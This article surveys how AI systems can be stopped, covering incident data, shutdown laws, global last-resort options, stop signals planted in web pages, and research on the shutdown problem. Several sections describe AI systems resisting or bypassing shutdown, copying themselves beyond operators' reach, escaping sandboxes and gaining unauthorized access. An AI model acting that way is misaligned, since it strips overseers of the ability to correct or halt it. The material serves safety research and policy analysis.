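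Someone has to go to the site to shut off the backup generators and batteries, as the fire department did with the generators after the drone strike on AWS in the United Arab Emirates. To do this at site B, officials need the landlord's cooperation or the legal right to enter, and with either one they could have the landlord cut power to the right racks instead. Cutting the grid supply is therefore mostly a way to put a time limit on a host who refuses to cooperate.

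The cut also affects every other tenant in the building and, as Perez notes, may corrupt the logs investigators need. If the agent can set itself up on other machines before officials find it and issue an order, the cut is unlikely to stop it. Colgan and colleagues leave such agents out of their analysis.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under fixed rules. Perez settled their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

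In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The study counts only stops that interrupt the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study counts this as an incident without a stop because the harm was already over.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew it in 76, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest of these to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

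Perez also asked whether the system could have been stopped in the 972 incidents where it wasn't. The study found no incident in which stopping it would have been impossible in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. People can fail to act even when a stop button is clearly marked. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later.

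In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had set one up. For each of these, the study recorded whether the missing element was legal authority or technology:

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

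COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. People documented its errors and challenged them in court for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. For agentic systems, the means of stopping them was usually missing instead. The same was true in cases of physical harm, where legal gaps made up only 20% of the total.

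The reversal is based on only 35 agentic incidents. Of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. A car that can't detect a truck in time to brake has little in common with a program that pays invoices, so the study provides much less evidence about software agents than the headline percentage suggests.

The overall split also depends on a rule for classifying deepfakes and similar content. The study treated these cases as legal gaps, on the grounds that the law lacked a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening technology would classify many of them as technical gaps instead. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system. Perez rechecked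 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and found that five needed correction.

The 80% figure is also limited because the database catalogs things that went wrong, and may leave out systems that someone quietly stopped before they did harm. So the figure doesn't mean that people fail to stop 80% of dangerous systems.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. This may be because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because such systems are more dangerous, but the data don't show which.

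### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven include a binding requirement to stop something. Most of those seven apply to a service or to particular uses. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

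Only three of the 40 aim to stop a system in operation. Under a South Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no institution to carry it out. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies demand a suspension.

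Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build in a way for the person overseeing it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the organization using the system must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

No public authority can shut a system down directly. If a system breaks the rules, a national authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling the system for those who already use it. That deadline may be short enough for a biased hiring program, but not for an agent that is emptying bank accounts. The European Commission can also make the developer of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover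 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The stop-button requirement does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some and August 2, 2028, for others. Even after those dates, the requirement would probably not cover an agent that pays invoices, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

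None of the 40 documents covers a system's servers, processors or power supply. Officials who reached the last three rungs of the ladder would have to rely on general laws written for other purposes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It applies to systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. The company must also run the system for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it for the bill to apply, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

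Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage also counts.

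An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and chooses a measure in proportion to the danger.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. The government gets no access to its servers.
3. The company preserves the weights and records, notifies users where it can and confirms that it has complied. Officials can check this through audits and inspections.
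4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and can later go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. How much that would deter the company depends on what the system earns. A system with $500 million in annual revenue brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is nearly 15 times that. A system with $10 billion in annual revenue brings in about $27 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine.

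The bill would probably not cover the bookkeeping agent. The bookkeeping company runs the system but earns far less than $500 million from it, and the developer doesn't run that copy. The bill would probably not cover Colgan and colleagues' hacking firm either, for the same reason.

As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3. If it isn't, it will have to be reintroduced. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January. Even so, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

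Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy was about to introduce a Senate version of the kill switch bill and that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills.

### The case for a legal power to stop

Congressman Ted Lieu calls the incidents of 2026 "warning shots". He cites the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and three cases since April in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies during security tests. A contractor had given the models internet access they should not have had.

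Others doubt that companies will stop their own systems without a legal order. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off something that brings in revenue. It says that companies that saw models plan to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed.

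Operators' record of stopping their own systems in 2026 is mixed. About two weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test run on despite a warning, but the company later paused training twice on its own initiative. Pausing an internal training run is cheaper than shutting down a product with paying customers, so those pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if the dangerous system were its main source of income.

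The incidents Lieu cites support the case for some kind of law more than the case for this bill. Its emergency power covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The break-in at Hugging Face began inside such a test, and one of the models involved had not been released, so it is doubtful that the bill would have applied, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Exempting a test makes sense while it stays contained, because it is meant to provoke bad behavior, but makes much less sense once the system has reached somebody else's computers.

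### Misuse, false security and disruption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are very unlikely to be able to use the power in time to stop a cyberattack. He thinks they are far more likely to use it wrongly or cause problems that nobody foresees. The bill's wording is part of the risk. According to Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. Read broadly, this definition could cover many ordinary software faults, which would leave much to the secretary's judgment.

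Even if the bill were rejected, the government could still misuse the powers it already has. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June order against Anthropic showed that the government has an enormous power and no coherent rules on when to use it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would at least list the triggers for an order, require a proportionate response and let a court review the order. But it would add a new power without limiting the existing one, so officials could still use export controls when the Act's triggers weren't met.

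Thierer also objects that companies would treat the legal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Whether they could depends on the Department of Homeland Security's rules, which would be due 90 days after the bill became law. If the rules only required a documented shutdown command, they would give false security, because the command might never have been tried. Requiring regular tests, through controls the system can't reach, would make it harder to comply through documentation alone. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) illustrates the need for such controls with an imagined opening scene in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

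A shutdown would also disrupt everyone who relies on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The bill partly addresses it by allowing limited measures before a full shutdown. It also lets officials require a company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, though an earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault.

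The harm from a stop can also outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez. An order to stop a model because of a fault in one customer's agent could be too broad in the same way.

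*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, *Lawfare*, 2026) objects that it is unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names the official, the measures and the triggers. But Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals generally settle who should decide to stop a system and not how anyone would do it, and the bill has the same gap. It requires the company to carry out the order, which may be enough if the company is reluctant but fears the fine, but not if it has lost control of its own machines.

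### Systems with copies around the world

Every measure described so far requires someone to know which machines to stop. If a system has copied itself to thousands of unknown computers in many countries, there is no operator who can be ordered to shut it down and no single building to disconnect. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts for stopping a system that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose them because each might work worldwide and because the United States could, in theory, carry out each one alone and at short notice.

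One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy wires and circuits by creating sudden high voltages in them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to create 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts. Data centers may well have this kind of protection, and many modern electronics can also withstand small shocks. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

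A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field is above 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Covering a tenth of that with a strong pulse would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere takes time to recover between them.

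The pulse would also wreck power grids that people need to survive and to fight the system. If the system had shielded machines or stored backups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a surprise attack and might respond with their own weapons.

Another option is to shut down the internet by interfering with the routing of data, disabling name lookups, or disconnecting cables and equipment. This could slow the system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But Vermeer thinks a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, because the internet has many redundant routes under many owners. Even a partial shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and the people hunting for the copies would lose their own means of communication. The copies would keep running on whatever machines they had, which counts against the law professor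 Thinh Nguyen's view that shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the system.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs to find the system and destroy it or crowd it out. This would be more selective than the other two, but the tools are speculative. They might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them as well.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop a system that has spread worldwide, so preventing this situation is of the highest importance, and countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The assessment leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so it doesn't rule out stopping a system earlier. It suggests acting while the system is still on machines that somebody can identify.

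### Stopping an agent through what it reads

Some researchers have tried to stop agents without controlling the machines that run them. An agent that browses the web reads the pages it visits, so a website's owner could include a message meant to make a harmful agent stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a test of this idea.

The test uses 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data. The researchers gave them to agents running on several models, including one whose safety training had been removed. In each run, the second page the agent visited contained a stop signal. The researchers recorded whether the agent refused before seeing the signal, stopped immediately on seeing it, stopped partway through or finished the task. The first two outcomes need to be separated because a refusal before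 the agent sees the signal is not evidence that the signal works.

The agents also received 250 harmless tasks. A signal that stopped every agent would get a perfect score on the harmful requests, but would also block a customer's shopping assistant or the bookkeeping agent doing legitimate work.

None of the four kinds of signal stopped agents reliably. The chance that an agent stopped varied greatly with the model behind it, and every signal also disrupted agents doing harmless work. The signals would work less well in real use, because the test ensured that the signal reached the agent. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might drop the text containing the signal.

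A website could still use such a signal as extra protection, since adding one takes little effort and requires nobody's permission. But the signal works only if the model reads it and complies. Refusing the agent's credentials or cutting the power to its server doesn't depend on how the model responds.

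## Whether a system has reason to let itself be stopped

A stop signal on a web page works only if the model complies, and an orderly shutdown also requires the agent to behave properly for a few more minutes. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Researchers have since asked whether a capable system would allow this. In this literature, a system "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to that outcome when others are available, so the arguments don't assume that a machine fears death.

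### Why most goals seem to favor staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the longer version, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
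2. Systems with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. Shutdown would end their running, so they are likely to avoid it.

The first step is plausible for a system with one unfinished task. If the bookkeeping agent's only goal is to pay a supplier on Friday, a shutdown on Wednesday would prevent the agent from achieving it. There are exceptions, such as when the system has already achieved its goal or another copy will achieve it just as well.

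Thorstad objects mainly to the second step. A system may have several goals, and avoiding shutdown may help one while harming another. The bookkeeping agent could pay more invoices by staying on, but if it also gives weight to its operator's wishes, resisting an order to stop would go against them. Nobody can tell whether a system has reason, on balance, to avoid shutdown without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each.

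Thorstad also argues that the conclusion is too weak to show that AI threatens humanity's survival. It would have to show that systems would resist shutdown even when staying on leads to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would also defeat many of their goals. This objection has less force for ordinary emergencies. A few fraudulent payments don't interfere with the goal of paying invoices quickly, so an agent with that goal gains nothing from stopping.

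*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes the argument with a system that maximizes its expected reward. The system earns zero forever after shutdown, but still earns a positive reward in some states that people regard as catastrophic. It can also tamper with its reward and replace it with a higher constant. Such a system has no reason to choose shutdown. The result depends on the designers having assigned a positive reward to a catastrophe, a mistake they would try to avoid but might not notice.

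Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar ask which goals a system is likely to learn. Many goals can produce the same good behavior in training, and the two researchers assume that all of these are equally likely. They then consider a trained system in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state it can return to repeatedly. For any goal that favors shutdown, swapping the values it gives to being off and to the repeatable state produces another goal that fits the training just as well. This new goal favors staying on, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. If there are ten repeatable states, goals that favor staying on outnumber those that favor shutdown by about ten to one.

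Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. Similarly, a model that has learned to obey shutdown requests in many situations may obey them in a new one. That is a good reason to doubt the ten-to-one figure, but experiments are needed to show how far such obedience extends.

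### What corrigibility asks of a system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the alternative. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist. A corrigible system meets four conditions:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
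- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes, and builds the same property into any new systems it creates.

The condition about repairs matters most when a system loses contact. If site A of the bookkeeping service can no longer receive commands, its shutdown button is in effect broken. An agent that only avoids resisting shutdown orders could keep paying invoices, without telling anyone, until its credentials expired. A corrigible agent would report the fault over any channel it is allowed to use, and would not treat the missing supervision as permission to do more.

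Repair is harder to get right than reporting, because an engineer may have cut the link on purpose. The agent should therefore use only repairs the operator has approved in advance. The condition about preserving control also rules out moving the agent's work to a machine the operator can't reach, even if clients would otherwise wait for their payments.

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make a system shut down safely when somebody pressed its button, and would give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. None of the proposals met all the conditions, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where three of the four authors worked.

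One of the main proposals, utility indifference, gives the system a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected from continuing to run. The system then gains nothing by resisting shutdown, but it also has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. If reporting a broken button takes even a little effort, an indifferent system has a reason to leave it broken.

### The off-switch game

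*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the system can treat this as evidence that its plan was bad.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent could pay a large invoice early in return for a discount. If the client has cash to spare, this is worth +10 to the client. If the client needs the cash for payroll, it is worth −8. The agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the client knows which is true. The agent has three choices:

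| Choice | Cash to spare (0.6) | Cash needed (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay without asking | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Propose the payment and let the client decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent pays without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it asks first, a reliable client approves the payment only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The client's veto prevents an expected loss of 3.2.

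The same reasoning works for any action. Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the system doesn't know. Acting at once yields the average of *U*, and switching off yields zero. If the system defers, a reliable person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so deferring yields the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero. That average is at least as high as the yield from acting at once or switching off, and it is higher than both if the system thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem.

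The result depends on the person making an informed choice. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, regardless of whether the payment was good, waiting would yield only half of 2.8. An agent that expected its operator to switch it off just as randomly would have a reason to disable the switch.

The agent's incentive to defer also depends on the person being the only source of information. If the agent could read the client's payroll schedule and learn for certain whether the cash was needed, it could reach the same value of 6 without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. So the incentive shrinks as the system learns what the person knows.

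### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the client gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, whichever case is true. Deferring now yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 8 × *q* = 6 − 9.2*q*.

This is more than 2.8 only while *q* is below 3.2 ÷ 9.2, or about 0.35. If the client decides by flipping a coin, the value falls to 1.4, so the agent would do better to pay without asking.

The limit becomes much stricter as the agent grows more confident. If the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the client has cash to spare, acting at once yields 9.1 and deferring yields 9.5 − 9.9*q*. Deferring is then better only if the client errs less than about 4% of the time. The agent has the same incentive to overrule the client whether or not its confidence is justified.

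People are usually more careful when the stakes are high, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The chance of a wrong answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(|*U*|/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 4, the client wrongly rejects the good payment about 8% of the time and wrongly approves the bad one about 12% of the time. Deferring yields about 5.2, still well above 2.8.

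They don't think a system should always defer. In their example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool with no other passenger. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly certain what to do and the toddler is a poor judge. But a system might wrongly judge a competent operator to be as unreliable as the toddler.

A designer could encourage deference by making the system less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, this strengthens the system's incentive to wait but lowers the value of its work, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which too much certainty weakens the system's reason to accept a shutdown and too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to be useful.

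### When the answer does not arrive

In the original game, the person's answer always gets through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not model a failing link, but their game can be extended so that the link fails with probability *s*. If the client is again reliable and failures are independent of the payment, asking yields 6 when the link works. When the link fails, the agent receives no answer and needs a default.

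If the agent pays on silence, the total is

6(1 − *s*) + 2.8*s* = 6 − 3.2*s*.

If it stops on silence, the total is

6(1 − *s*) + 0 = 6 − 6*s*.

If the link fails one time in ten, paying on silence yields 5.68 and stopping yields 5.4. The gap is always *s* times the action's expected value, which is 2.8 here, so the better default depends on whether that value is positive or negative. If an early payment would cost a client without spare cash 20 instead of 8, its expected value would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping on silence would be better however often the link failed.

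A rule that requires the agent to stop when it gets no reply can also discourage it from asking. With the original numbers, if the link fails more than about 53% of the time, asking under that rule is worth less than paying at once, which is worth 2.8. An operator who wants the agent to ask has to keep the link reliable or block unapproved payments.

Silence may also be evidence. Suppose the link fails by accident 10% of the time. When it works and the payment is bad, the client responds half the time by cutting the agent off instead of replying. The chance of silence is then 10% if the payment is good and 55% if it is bad. After hearing nothing, the agent should put the chance of a bad payment at

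(0.4 × 0.55) ÷ (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.10) ≈ 79%.

The payment looked worthwhile before the silence, but its expected value is now about −4.1, so the agent should stop. A system that ignores the possibility that it was disconnected deliberately will act too often.

All these calculations use the agent's own estimates. A dead man's switch stops the machine whatever the agent has calculated, so it is valuable when those estimates are wrong but a poor choice when they are good.

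### A system with the wrong objective

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a system learns a person's goals from the person's actions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the game fails in the situation where people most need an off switch. The theorem assumes that the system correctly represents what the person might want. If a programmer has made a mistake in that representation, an instruction to stop may have no effect on the system's choice.

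In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the system counts the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the person recommends. It therefore causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the expected value is negative.

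Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey then considers several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order | Works, with an expected value of 0.9, if the system cannot avoid the point where the order takes effect |
| The same, but the system can avoid that point | The faulty system avoids it, and the expected value is negative again |
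| Add a large reward for shutting down | The system shuts down even when nothing is wrong, so it is useless |
| Compensate it for shutting down (utility indifference) | Works if avoiding the button costs the system slightly, fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain |

The slight gain could come from something as minor as reusing the button's parts or computing resources for another purpose.

Carey concludes that people need a shutdown button for when every other assurance has failed, so the button should depend on as few assurances as possible. Getting one small, verified module right is more realistic than getting everything a system believes about human values right. The off-switch game still helps explain why a well-built assistant would accept correction, but it offers much less protection against a badly built one.

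### When the person and the system know different things

Even a system with the right objective may have reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the system does. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

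| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Although the assistant shares the user's interests and the user is perfectly rational, the best plan has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time.

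If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could approve only the two good combinations, for a value of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also construct cases in which a partial improvement, either giving the person more information or letting the system send one more message, makes the system defer less.

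They also construct cases in which the system defers less because the person can send fewer messages. A damaged link may still carry an occasional yes or no but not the reasons for it, so an operator can't assume that an agent designed to defer under normal conditions will defer as often over a poor connection.

The model covers a single decision and assumes that the person is rational and that asking for their attention has no downside. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL system shuts down whenever a vigilant person would want it to. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. A system that has lost contact with its operator will often fail to meet the second.

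### Learning without avoiding interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem, in which a system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid whatever tends to get it interrupted, even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose a learning agent can choose between two tasks. The large task earns 10 points if completed, but supervisors interrupt half the attempts midway, and the agent then earns nothing. The small task earns 6 points, and supervisors never interrupt it. If the agent values each task by the average points it actually received, it values the large task at 5 and learns to avoid interruption by choosing the small one.

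Other methods, called off-policy, judge each step by the best that could follow it. In Q-learning, the best-known example, the best continuation at the halfway point of the large task is still worth 10, so the interruption doesn't lower the task's value. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong show that off-policy methods can learn the best behavior as if nobody had interfered, if interruptions stay within certain limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning in effect ignores possible future changes to the agent's behavior.

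The main weakness is that the result covers only what a system learns from interruptions, not how it behaves if it already understands what an off switch does and plans around it. A practical drawback is that an agent that never takes a shutdown into account has no reason to leave its work in a safe state beforehand, or to report that the switch has stopped working.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks when an agent would interfere with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth nothing. If there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button, leaving it alone is worth 5, while interfering to lower that chance to 10% is worth 9.

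Thornley's first theorem generalizes this. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. In Thorstad's account, the proof needs six assumptions. Most require the agent's preferences to be consistent in ordinary ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Thornley also proves that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up to influence the button.

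Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button, and not about the interference itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it on command. An AI system could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when someone asks it to. People also seldom ask for an urgent shutdown without a reason, so the request itself gives the system information.

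Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that training would have to instill this dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. They therefore disagree about how much concern for people's wishes ordinary training produces. Carey's example is also relevant, because a system with a faulty objective may receive a request to stop and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

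Thornley's remedy is to train agents that have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. They should prefer one outcome to another only when both last equally long. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained such agents in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when it is equally likely to choose each available run length, and on usefulness, which measures how many of the coins available within the chosen run length it collects. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

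Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect nine. An ordinary learner extends it. A neutral agent extends it only half the time and averages five coins, yet still gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. It would extend the game no more often if the longer game offered 999 coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

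How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If the bookkeeping company sets the agent's hours, the agent rarely has to choose between a short run and a long one, so neutrality is a minor drawback. It would be a much greater drawback for an agent that has to keep a long project going by itself, for example by renewing its own server rental.

### Giving a system the goal of shutting down

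*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests giving a system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

Conitzer describes one sandbox inside another, with a simple off switch between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. Any ability that would worry the developers should also be enough to get out of the inner sandbox and reach the switch. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it. If the system ever gained unrestricted internet access, or the ability to talk a person into opening a page, using that page would be the quickest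 way to achieve its main goal.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes a similar proposal. It also considers an objection from Soares and colleagues that such a system would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by behaving badly on purpose. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it seems. The incentive still conflicts with the usual understanding of corrigibility, under which a system should try neither to prevent nor to cause its own shutdown.

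Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would keep developers from ever creating a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities lies above a lesser set that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system at an intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
- That system really does press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

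The main technical weakness is the requirement that the system press the switch at once, because developers can't simply install a goal. Training may produce a system that appears to seek shutdown during tests but does something else afterwards. Even a system with the right goal might first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. The requirement that developers stop is a human weakness, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns end. Conitzer also warns that people might come to depend on a system that one day reaches the switch.

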